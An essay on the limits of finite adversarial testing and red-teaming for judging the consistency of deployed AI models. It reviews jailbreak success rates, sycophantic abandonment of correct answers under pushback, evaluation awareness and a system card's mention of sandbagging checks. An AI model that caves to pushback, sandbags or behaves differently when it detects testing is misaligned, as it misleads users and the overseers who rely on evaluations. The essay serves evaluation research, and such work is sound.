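# What finite adversarial testing can and cannot establish about the consistency of deployed AI models

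## What adversarial testing is, and the parts of a claim based on it

Adversarial testing of an AI model means questioning or using the model with the aim of making it fail. Companies do this before they release a model, and outside auditors and government institutes do it as well. They all test for a limited time, then draw conclusions about how the model will behave in public use. Those conclusions are especially hard to judge when they concern consistency, which means that a model's answers and conduct agree within a conversation, across repeated and reworded prompts, and between testing and public use. Consistency is harder to judge because a single dangerous answer is already a failure, while an inconsistency involves at least two answers, and the second may come long after testing ends.

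### How a model answers, and what users meet

Most of the models tested are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature affects which token the software picks. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks unlikely tokens more often. The same question can therefore get different answers.

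So a model that gives a good answer to a prompt on one try may give a worse one on the next. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that if a prompt has a 1 percent chance of producing a forbidden answer on each try, there is about a 98 percent chance of getting at least one in 392 tries, the number that one published attack used per prompt. They also sent 160 prompts, with no trickery in the wording, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, fifty times each at a high temperature. For 83 percent of the prompts, at least one of the fifty answers counted as a failure. An earlier study had put the same prompts to the same model once each and reported 31 percent. The two studies differed in scoring and settings, so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of repetition.

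Users interact with a deployed system rather than the bare model. The system includes the model, its system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), filters, tools, memory and serving software. These other components can greatly change test results. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026, are the same underlying model, according to their developer, Anthropic. But Fable 5 has classifiers that detect cybersecurity requests and hand them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. A reader could not tell from a test result for "the model" which of the two systems was tested.

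### Four kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed list of inputs with a fixed scoring rule. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is the most reused dataset in the 76 papers that *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and every model faces the same questions. But they don't allow follow-up questions, because the next question is the same whether the model's answer was evasive or frank.

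Red-teaming is organised adversarial testing by people or models. Red-teamers can follow up, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this ability to adapt to the particular system as a key advantage over benchmarks. In manual red-teaming, people ask the questions. A session is one exchange between a tester and a system, with a first turn, a last turn and a transcript. A campaign is a planned series of sessions in which later probes may depend on earlier results. The scale of red-teaming varies enormously. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude. Crowdworkers spent thirty to fifty minutes on a task, whereas two exercises ran for six or seven months before release.

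In automated red-teaming, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge, usually a third model, scores the answer. In many set-ups the score goes back to the attacker, which revises its prompt and tries again. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, recommend automation because manual work is slow and costly, but they warn that the attack success rate (the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful) may differ from one run to the next.

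A public competition lets anyone test the system, sometimes for prize money. The best-known took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Competitions attract testers no company would have thought to hire, but each has little time. Feffer and colleagues found in 2024 that time limits led crowdsourced teams to focus on failures that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested.

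Developers combine these methods. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists offline tests, testing for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) by its own staff and by outsiders, new rounds of automated red-teaming, and repeat tests of old jailbreaks.

### A borrowed and loosely used term

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to test the security of classified systems. In computer security, a red team has the fairly clear job of breaking into a particular network.

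The term "red-teaming" lost precision when it moved to AI. A US executive order on AI safety defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which could cover almost any kind of testing. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by method. In 20 of them people attacked the model by hand, 42 used AI models to help, 14 used search algorithms that keep altering a prompt until the model fails, and 28 targeted a particular weak point, such as poor support for a rare language. The papers shared no definition of red-teaming. The survey also covered six red-teaming exercises, all of which found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

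The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) reported from a workshop that the definition of red-teaming is still "fuzzier" in AI than in cybersecurity, and that people use the term interchangeably with capability elicitation (finding out what a model can do). *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 survey, covers 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. The instructions to testers varied along thirteen dimensions, and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

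An experiment in that follow-up shows that the looseness has practical effects. The researchers kept the attacker model, its method and its settings fixed and varied only the instructions, using 45 versions in 22,500 attacks on five open models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they spelled out a definition of harm. Two teams could both truthfully report that they had red-teamed the same system, even if one found markedly more successful attacks because their unpublished instructions differed.

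### The five parts of a claim

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why a bare result means so little. The rate of failure in a test does not belong to the model alone. It depends on the model, the procedure for drawing out failures, the scoring rule, the threat model (who might do what harm, and how) and the way of sampling. A change in any of the last four changes the number while the model stays the same. The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues ends in a list of questions for organisers that covers similar ground, from the version under test to the make-up of the team. For someone reading a test result, all this comes down to five parts:

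1. The system: which version of the model, with which system prompt, filters, tools and settings.
2. The property: what counts as a failure, and who or what decides.
3. The conditions: which inputs, from what source and in what language, how long the sessions lasted, and whether testers could bring in new subjects.
4. The testers' effort: how many people or models tried, with what skill, time, access and instructions, and how often they find the fault in a system known to have it.
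5. The confidence: how many independent trials there were, how many failed, and what limit on the failure rate follows.

Published claims seldom have all five parts. In a system card, the technical report that a developer publishes about a model, Anthropic wrote of Claude Mythos 5.1: "Our monitoring did not find any instances of sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance on a test). The sentence went on to other kinds of misconduct. A summary line like this has to be short, but readers can't tell from it alone whether the search was thorough or cursory. The detail isn't always available elsewhere, either. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials behind a harm rate.

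Take the barest form of such a sentence: "No failures were found in testing." Suppose that it concerns a bank's customer assistant and that the property is consistency within a conversation. With invented details, the full claim might read:

> Between 9 and 20 November 2026, 520 paid testers without special training each held one thirty-minute session in English with the bank's customer assistant. They used build 4.2, with the system prompt, filters and account tools that customers get. Each tester started from a subject drawn at random from the previous month's customer conversations, could change the subject, and tried to make the assistant contradict itself. Two readers searched every transcript for a pair of answers that could not both be true, and found none. With 95 percent confidence, fewer than 0.57 percent of such sessions contain a contradiction that these readers would catch. When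 the same procedure was used on a copy of the assistant built to contradict itself about overdraft fees, it exposed the fault in 17 of 20 sessions.

Only the 0.57 percent figure here has a source. Kaur gives it as the upper limit after no failures in 520 independent trials. It applies to the example only because each session had a different tester and no tester passed on what they had learned. If one expert had asked 520 questions, choosing each based on the previous answer, Kaur would count them as a single trial.

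The long version sounds more modest than the short one but is far more useful. Readers can see that it does not cover skilled attackers, two-hour conversations, customers who write in Polish, or build 4.3. Its last sentence also reports that the test missed a planted fault in three of twenty sessions. According to Kaur, developers often build such deliberately faulty models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

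### Presence and absence

A real contradiction in any one of those 520 sessions would have proved that the assistant can contradict itself, but finding none does not prove that it cannot. CSET makes the same point about red-teaming in general, which it says can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none.

The classic statement comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but since nobody knew in advance which ones, every one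 had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can establish a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, and that one has to reason from its internal structure that if certain cases work, the others must work as well.

Dijkstra's remark is too blunt as a general law, and it was disputed early. At a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969, whose proceedings Buxton and Randell (1970) edited as *Software Engineering Techniques*, the computer scientist Alan Perlis argued that a number of well-chosen test cases would exhaust the problem. Dijkstra replied with a shorter version of his remark; a mailing-list post, *CbyC and unit testing*, reproduces the exchange. Perlis was partly right, because tests can prove the absence of bugs in three situations, which the software writer Hillel Wayne describes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. The first is when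 a program has so few possible inputs that someone can try them all. Tests also prove absence for the inputs actually tried, even when there are infinitely many others. Finally, if a proof shows that the inputs in a class either all pass or all fail, one test per class is enough.

Language models don't fit these exceptions well. When a model samples its answers, trying an input doesn't settle how the model will respond to it, because the next sample may differ. But if an assistant accepted only forty set questions and always gave the same answer to each, forty tests would establish what it says until someone changed it.

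Contrary to what the remark implies, a bug is not always plain to see once it appears, and a test can report a failure that isn't one. Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 model responses to eight automatic evaluators of the kind researchers use to score attacks. The share of attacks scored as successful ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, depending on the evaluator and the model. For one model, an evaluator flagged 34 responses that the human annotator had not counted as harmful, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A prompt can also be wrongly labeled as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one well-known set of "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model may answer without breaking any reasonable policy. An apparent contradiction may not be real either, since "the branch closes at five" and "the branch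 closes at six" conflict only if both answers concern the same day.

Even a genuine failure may carry less weight than its finder supposes. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears, which leaves open whether anyone could have used it. A single failure in many trials may also be evidence that the failure rate is low. By Kaur's formula, one failure in 520 independent trials favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about seven to one.

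## What it means for a model to be consistent

The long claim about the bank's assistant covered contradictions within a conversation. An assistant that never contradicts itself within a conversation could still quote two customers different fees for the same transfer, which most people would also call inconsistent. *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), a survey of research since 2019, found many narrow definitions of consistency, some of which contradict each other. Six properties matter most in adversarial testing, and testers have to look for their violations in different places.

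| Property | A violation by the bank's assistant | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No contradiction within a session | It says that a transfer is free, and later that the same transfer costs £3. | One transcript |
| The same answer on repetition | Two customers type the identical question and get different fees. | A comparison of two transcripts |
| The same answer to equivalent wordings | It answers yes to "Is the transfer free?" and yes to "Will I pay for the transfer?" | A comparison of two transcripts |
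| Holding a correct answer under challenge | It gives the right fee, then a wrong one when the customer objects. | One transcript, for a reader who knows the right fee |
| Agreement between words and actions | It says that it always asks before moving money, then moves some without asking. | One transcript, if it includes a log of actions |
| The same conduct in testing and in use | It asks before 99 percent of transfers in testing and before 90 percent of the same kinds of transfer in use. | Only rates over many sessions |

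The last column covers whether a violation has happened at all. Testers always need many sessions to learn how often a model commits violations, because its answers vary.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. An assistant that tells every customer that the branch closes at six, when it closes at five, is consistent, so agreement between a model's answers doesn't prove that they are correct. But if two answers contradict each other, at least one of them is false, so a model that got every fact right would never contradict itself about facts. Testers who find a contradiction can therefore prove that a model has made an error without knowing the right answer.

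Accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show how errors are distributed across questions. Suppose two models each answer 97 percent of questions correctly. The first always fails the same 3 percent and passes the rest. The second has a 3 percent chance of failing any question each time someone asks it. Over four tries at one question, the first model gives four right answers or four wrong ones, while the second gets all four right only 89 percent of the time (0.97 to the fourth power). Users of the first model can at least learn which questions to avoid. A benchmark with only one try per question can't distinguish the two models.

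Consistency is different from safety. A model that explains how to build a bomb whenever anyone asks is consistent, while one that refuses nine times in ten is inconsistent but somewhat safer, though not by much if an attacker can keep asking.

### Contradictions within a session

Contradictions range from obvious to subtle. *SKG-Eval* (2026), which describes software that stores a model's claims as a graph and searches it for conflicts, gives an obvious case, in which an assistant first says compound interest "grows linearly with time" and later says it "grows exponentially". *RankJudge* (2026) presents a generator of test conversations, and its instructions for planting a subtle contradiction suggest changing "primary factor" to "one of several factors". Strictly speaking, both descriptions can be true, because a primary factor may be one of several. Two careful readers could score that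 transcript differently, so testers need to decide what counts as a contradiction before they read.

One way to make the rule exact is to keep a commitment set for each session, containing every statement the model has affirmed and the negation of every statement it has denied. The model has contradicted itself if these statements can't all be true. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, also count whatever follows from an answer as a commitment. On their account, a model that answers that Paris is the capital of France is also committed to Paris being a city in France, whether or not anyone asks about it.

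Three or more answers can be inconsistent together even when any two of them are compatible. An example is "the branch opens every weekday", "the 25th is a weekday" and "the branch is closed on the 25th". *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of moral self-consistency, translates a model's responses into logical statements and compares the responses two at a time, so it would miss a conflict that arises only among three. The two readers in the bank example would also have missed such a conflict, because they looked only for contradictory pairs.

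Role-play makes a model's consistency harder to judge. A model that has just explained that the Earth orbits the Sun will say that the Sun orbits the Earth when a user asks it to play Aristotle. The second statement belongs to the character, so it doesn't contradict the first, and a reader can keep a separate commitment set for each character. But this assumes that a role changes only what the model says. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested that assumption.

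They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and with fifteen characters, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. For each character, they collected false claims that the character would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible ether carries light. They wrote such a claim into the conversation as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. They also used truth probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true.

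The results depended on how the model had acquired the character. After training on 300 question-and-answer examples in character, it played the part convincingly but defended the character's false beliefs only 14 percent of the time and reasoned from them 35 percent of the time. Its probe readings hardly changed. A more thorough procedure called Open Character Training raised the two percentages to 62 and 70. The researchers also trained a copy on bad medical advice, which is known to make models broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment. That copy defended 56 percent of the false claims it was tested on and reasoned from 82 percent. Its probe readings for the worst historical falsehoods, on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), rose by 0.28, compared with 0.05 for the lightly trained characters.

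One model playing Darwin may drop the ether as soon as someone objects, while another goes on to reason from it. The two could look the same in a transcript that ends before the objection. The study used open models well behind the best of 2026, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may track how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model represents it as true. Their two behavioural tests don't have that weakness, and any tester can add them to a session that involves role-play.

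### The same question again, and in other words

"The fee is £3" and "You'll pay three pounds" give the same answer in different words. A repetition test therefore has to compare content, which is easy for a number or a multiple-choice letter and harder for a page of advice. If another model judges whether two long answers agree, that judge's mistakes will look like inconsistency in the model under test.

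*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) avoids most of this difficulty by using simple questions with definite answers. Its 544 prompts, some with images, are grouped into families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Each family started from a prompt that people find easy but that at least one of five current models had failed at least once in four tries.

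They then tested 18 models from leading developers. On a single try, the best five answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly. When a model had to answer every prompt in a family correctly on every try, the same five averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. The lowest score among the twelve models whose results the researchers chart was 18.6 percent.

Any model that sometimes errs will score lower when it has to succeed several times in a row, which explains part of the fall from about 97 to 86 percent. The stricter score also measures correctness, so a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would fail despite being consistent. That hardly affects the top five models, because each succeeded at least once in every family, so the families they failed must contain both right and wrong answers. But the prompts in a family are related rather than equivalent, and one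 may be harder than another. The 86 percent figure is also not an estimate for everyday questions, because the researchers selected prompts that models had failed before. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so an assistant that handles only text might do considerably better.

Rewording alone seems to rarely change strong models' answers, at least on clear questions. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared verdicts on ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios. Five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine of the ten pairs, whether or not they reasoned at length first. With so few pairs, the uncertainty on each score is about twenty percentage points either way. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) addresses the more worrying case in which a model answers a factual question correctly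 but fails an equivalent paraphrase. Such a model has probably learned the fact but doesn't produce it reliably. To confirm that the wording caused the failure, a tester has to ask each version several times, since the model might also have failed the original on a second try.

Opposite questions make a neat test of rewording. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven recent models short moral stories and asked either "was the action wrong?" or "was the action acceptable?" A consistent model says yes to exactly one of the two. Huang and Zhang define the yes/no bias as

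P(yes to "wrong") + P(yes to "acceptable") − 1

which is 1 for a model that always says yes, −1 for one that always says no, and 0 for a consistent one. They found that when a user pushes back, models drift towards "no", whichever question the user asked. Since "no" to one question is the opposite verdict to "no" to the other, a tester who used only one phrasing would mistake part of that drift for a change of moral opinion. A bias of zero doesn't prove consistency, though. A model that said yes to both questions half the time and no to both the other half would also score zero.

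The largest effects appear when the same request arrives in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing a short program into parts, and a simulated user revealed at most one part per turn. Across fifteen models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance fell from 90 percent with the full instructions to 65 percent with the split ones. The models' best runs got only a little worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew sharply. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to the models often proposing a full solution before they had the details, then relying on it too heavily. The problem persisted in newer models. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7 to 48.5 percent on tasks of this kind.

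Whether this violates the third property depends on what counts as an equivalent question. By the last turn, the model has all the information in the original instruction, so its final answer ought to be as good as if it had received the instruction all at once. A tester who accepts that reasoning should split requests across several turns as well as paraphrase them, because customers often explain what they want bit by bit.

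### Holding an answer under challenge

A customer may have a good reason to object. If the assistant quotes £3 and the customer replies that she has a student account, for which transfers are free, the assistant should change its answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou similarly allow that people often retract a claim when they learn something new, and that it would be incoherent to keep both the claim and its negation. So a change of answer violates the fourth property only if the first answer was right and the challenge offers no good reason to abandon it.

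In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) challenged models' correct answers with arguments that gave no good reason to change them. They had seven models write short arguments for wrong answers to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In a fresh session, a model answered a question, and if it was right, it received an argument for a wrong option and answered again. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, abandoned 97.3 percent of its correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4 percent, and Qwen3.5-35B had the lowest rate, at 17.5 percent. When GPT-5.1 was told that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, its rate rose to 30.4 percent. The models' reasoning modes were switched off, and stronger models have appeared since, so the best current systems may abandon fewer correct answers.

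A low flip rate is not always good, because a model that never changes its answer never corrects itself. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that pushback moved the two models to a wrong answer in 42 and 43 percent of cases where they were right at first, but to the right answer in only 12.5 and 14 percent of cases where they were wrong. A later study of eight models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), found that this imbalance shrinks as models grow. At about seven or eight billion parameters, which is still small by current standards, pushback corrects wrong answers at about the same rate as it spoils right ones.

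A model may also change its answer just because someone asked again. Huang and Zhang controlled for this by replaying each conversation with only the user's objection deleted. They then subtracted the rate of changed answers in these replays from the rate with the objection present. Without such a control, a transcript in which a model drops a right answer after an objection doesn't establish that the objection caused the change.

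With the control in place, the models' rankings under two kinds of objection were almost unrelated. Some objections stated the opposite opinion, and others questioned the answer without offering one. On the moral stories, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 percentage points, but a mild query raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the query raised the rate more (22 points) than the opinion did (13). Neither moved Claude Opus 5, even on stories where its first answers varied. Huang and Zhang did not treat the stories' consensus verdicts as the truth, so these figures measure steadiness and not the loss of correct answers. Even so, they show that a single robustness score reveals little unless the tester reports the wording of the challenge.

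The effect of pushback was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's answers were already divided than on those where it always gave the same verdict. A test of mostly clear cases will therefore understate how easily a user can shift the model on a close one.

"I don't know" doesn't fit neatly into any of these counts. An assistant that gave that answer to everything would never contradict itself, so finding no contradictions means little unless the tester also reports how many definite answers the assistant gave. If the assistant names the right fee and then says it isn't sure, it has abandoned a correct answer without giving a wrong one. Whether a tester counts this as a flip can change the result. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, a small Qwen model switched to wrong answers more often under simple pushback than under emotional appeals. When abandoned answers were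 also counted, emotional appeals appeared to have the larger effect, though this second difference was not statistically significant. It makes sense to report wrong answers and abandoned answers separately.

### Words and actions

The proof experiment by Arkoudas and Batzoglou gives the clearest measure of a gap between what models do and what they say. The researchers gave models 300 logic problems and asked for proofs in a simple notation in which each step is a claim that one statement follows from a few others. A program checked each step. For nine leading models of 2025 and early 2026, they took every proof that contained a logical error, picked one bad step and asked the model that wrote it whether the step was valid. Every model rejected every bad step it was asked about and supplied a counterexample.

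Many of the errors were elementary. In one proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded A10 from "A8 or A10" and A8, which is like concluding that it is snowing because it is either raining or snowing and it is raining. When asked about such a step in isolation, the same model rated it as trivial to judge. A human beginner who made this mistake in a proof would probably also make it in isolation, for lack of understanding. The models understood the step but failed to apply that understanding while writing a long proof.

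Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the missing quality epistemic stability, meaning that a model's judgments on one task are compatible with its judgments on a related one. They turn it into an index. If r is the share of a model's proofs that conflict with its own judgments of single steps, the index is

1 − log(1 + 5r) / log 6

which is 1 when no proofs conflict and 0 when all do. GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 0.62, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the lowest, 0.27. The researchers read the 0.62 as a nearly 40 percent chance that a given proof by GPT-5.2 conflicts with the model's own judgments, but that is a mistake. The logarithm deliberately penalises small shares of conflict more heavily, so the index is not a probability. The plain count for GPT-5.2 is 58 proofs out of 300, or 19 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it is 161, or 54 percent. These counts may be too low, since the researchers asked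 only about steps that really were wrong, and a model might also reject some of its correct ones.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that this kind of instability has one advantage, since a model that can recognise its errors when asked can help to repair them. A model with a high index may be "wrong in a unified and stable way", in which case asking it to check its own work won't help.

In conversation, a model can break a rule that it can still state. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a standing instruction, such as to answer in exactly three bullet points, continued each conversation for up to twelve turns, and then split it into two branches. In one branch, the user made the next request, and in the other, the user asked the model to restate the rule. In 89 percent of the failures they examined, the model could state the rule it had just broken.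 That percentage deserves little weight, because the study is small, one model accounts for much of the failure, and some of the logged version dates look wrong. The split design is still valuable because the reminder in one branch can't influence behaviour in the other.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured what models said and did before and after long exchanges. They asked models about moral dilemmas and safety, had them debate another model, then asked again. To measure behaviour, they gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool or action implied a position. After debate, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases and its behaviour in 40.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behaviour more often than its stated position, at 40 percent compared with 24.9 percent.

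Changing one's mind after ten rounds of argument isn't a fault in itself, especially on a dilemma with no agreed answer. A difference between how often a model's statements change and how often its behaviour changes is closer to an inconsistency, but it is hard to interpret because both rates are totals. Even if the rates were identical, the statements and behaviour could have changed on entirely different questions. The timing of the changes is more informative. In persuasion sessions, where one model tried to win the other over, stated positions shifted within the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing after that. A tester who holds short sessions and asks only for opinions could miss much of that change.

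Geng and colleagues also had models read long political texts, with nobody arguing for either side. Grok 4 then changed its stated position on 27.2 percent of political questions. After GPT-5 researched a subject on its own, it changed only 1.7 percent of its stated positions but 9.9 percent of its choices of action. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be steadier, but testers can use the same method on any system that keeps a long history. They ask a question, let the system do ordinary work, then ask again and watch what it does.

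### Testing and use

The sixth property is the hardest to check, because half of the evidence comes from outside the test. Even when testers have records of public use, a difference in failure rates doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in public use. Suppose the bank's assistant fails on 1 percent of simple questions and 10 percent of complicated ones. If nine in ten test questions are simple, it fails 1.9 percent of the time in testing. If customers ask simple and complicated questions equally often, it fails 5.5 percent of the time in use. The assistant behaves the same way in both settings, and the rates differ only because the test had a smaller share of complicated questions than customers ask.

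A model violates consistency only if it behaves differently on comparable inputs in testing and in deployment. One pair of transcripts can't establish this, because a model can give two different answers to the same question even within testing. The tester has to give the same system comparable inputs many times under both conditions and compare how often it behaves a given way in each. The model must also be unable to tell which condition it is in, because evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, can itself cause the difference.

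## Does surviving a finite session prove consistency when the tester can raise new topics?

Freedom from contradiction within a session should be the easiest of the six properties to test, because a single transcript can contain the whole violation. But every session ends with some subjects still not raised. The bank's assistant might answer a hundred questions about transfers consistently and then contradict itself on the next question, about mortgages.

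Medieval logicians studied an exact version of this problem. In the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, they wrote scores of treatises on *obligationes* (Latin for "obligations"), disputations in which one person tries to trap another in a contradiction before time runs out. Their rules let us work out what surviving a session proves. A careful reader of the transcript can often prove that the answers so far are consistent with each other, but nobody can prove from it that the respondent would have stayed consistent if the session had continued. Staying consistent depends less on which new topics come up than it seems to, and more on how the respondent reasons.

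### Burley's rules

An opponent puts forward sentences one at a time, and a respondent grants, denies or doubts each of them. The respondent agrees to defend the first sentence, the *positum*, as if it were true. It is usually false, since the respondent could easily defend a true one by telling the truth. *Interactive Logic in the Middle Ages* (Uckelman, 2012) quotes William of Ockham's description, from about 1323, of how the game ends. The opponent says "time is finished" whenever he pleases, and no one judges whether the respondent answered well until then.

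Walter Burley, who taught at Oxford, wrote the standard treatise in about 1302. His rules for the respondent come to this:

1. Grant the positum whenever the opponent puts it forward.
2. Grant whatever follows from the positum, together with everything you have already granted and the opposite of everything you have correctly denied.
3. Deny whatever is incompatible with those same sentences.
4. Treat any other sentence as irrelevant. Grant it if you know that it is true, deny it if you know that it is false, and doubt it if you don't know.

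The sentences listed in the second rule form what the last section called a commitment set. *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a short game that shows how the set grows. The respondent is not in Rome and is not a bishop.

| The opponent's sentence | Answer | Reason | Commitment set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are in Rome. | Accepted | It is false but possible. | {You are in Rome} |
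| You are not in Rome or you are a bishop. | Granted | The positum doesn't settle it, and it is true, because the respondent is not in Rome. | {You are in Rome; you are not in Rome or you are a bishop} |
| You are a bishop. | Granted | It follows from the two commitments above. | {You are in Rome; you are not in Rome or you are a bishop; you are a bishop} |

The middle sentence is true in reality because its first half is true, and an "or" sentence needs only one true half. But the respondent has agreed to say that he is in Rome, which makes the first half false within the game, so the second half has to be true. Burley saw nothing wrong with this. He told his readers that from a false positum an opponent can prove any other falsehood that is compatible with it. The three commitments don't contradict each other either, since a bishop can be in Rome.

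Now suppose the opponent asks about the bishop first. "You are a bishop" is irrelevant at that point, and false, so the respondent denies it. The "or" sentence then conflicts with what he has said, so he has to deny that too. Neither transcript contains a contradiction, but changing the order of the questions has reversed his answer about being a bishop. Even perfect play by Burley's rules therefore guarantees consistency only within a session, not the same answer when a question is repeated in another session.

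### Open vocabulary and two ways of winning

*Dialogical Properties of Obligationes* (Uckelman, 2010), a set of workshop slides, contrasts these disputations with dialogical logic, a game that Paul Lorenzen developed in the twentieth century for proving formulas valid. Lorenzen's game has a closed vocabulary. The player who defends a formula may not assert a basic statement until the attacker has asserted it, and the attacker gains nothing by introducing statements that the formula doesn't contain. The vocabulary of obligationes is open, so the opponent may raise any subject. Uckelman points out that he often has to, because the positum alone gives him too little to work with. For example, bishops had nothing to do with the respondent's being in Rome until the opponent connected them.

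An open vocabulary makes it hard to say when the respondent has won, because the opponent can always think of something else to ask. *Medieval Disputationes de obligationibus as Formal Dialogue Systems* (Uckelman, 2012) gives two definitions of winning. Under local winning, the opponent wins if the respondent's commitments can't all be true at the moment the opponent calls time, and otherwise the respondent wins. Under global winning, the opponent wins if the commitments become inconsistent at any point, however long the game lasts, and the respondent wins only if they never do. The respondent can't withdraw a commitment, so a local loss is also a global loss, but he may win locally only because the opponent gave up too early. Paul of Venice, writing around 1400, still awarded the game to a respondent whose opponent gave up before getting a contradiction.

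Uckelman concludes that a finite run without a contradiction doesn't guarantee that the positum is consistent, because the opponent may not yet have introduced the new basic statement that will lead the respondent into contradiction. Similarly, a model that has answered a hundred questions consistently may contradict itself on the next one. Uckelman's conclusion is correct, but her reason doesn't separate an inconsistent positum from a fault in the respondent's reasoning, and new topics bear on these two problems differently.

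### Why new topics can't trap a perfect respondent

If the positum is consistent and the respondent follows Burley's rules without a mistake, then after every answer there is at least one possible situation in which all the commitments are true. The proof is by induction, showing that the claim holds at the start and that each answer preserves it.

It holds at the start, because to call the positum consistent is to say that it is true in some possible situation. Now suppose that it holds after some number of answers, and that the opponent puts forward a new sentence, X. There are three cases:

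- X follows from the commitments. The respondent grants it. X is already true in every situation that makes the commitments true, so adding it rules out none of them.
- X is incompatible with the commitments. The respondent denies it and so adds "not X", which is already true in every one of those situations.
- X is irrelevant. Then some of the situations that make the commitments true make X true as well, and others make it false. If the respondent grants X, the situations in which it is true remain. If he denies it, the others remain. If he doubts it, he adds nothing and they all remain.

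At least one situation is left in every case, so the claim holds after the next answer and, by induction, after every answer. Uckelman states the same result for Burley's rules.

The proof doesn't depend on what X is about or on whether irrelevant sentences are true. The opponent can change the topic from Rome to mortgages without getting any closer to a contradiction. A respondent who answered each irrelevant sentence by tossing a coin would break Burley's fourth rule but never contradict himself. Uckelman's *Obligationes as Formal Dialogue Systems* accordingly treats winning the game and following its rules as separate things to check, and leaves open how much computation each check would take.

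A contradiction can therefore arise only if the respondent misapplies a rule or accepted an inconsistent positum at the start, and Uckelman identifies both causes.

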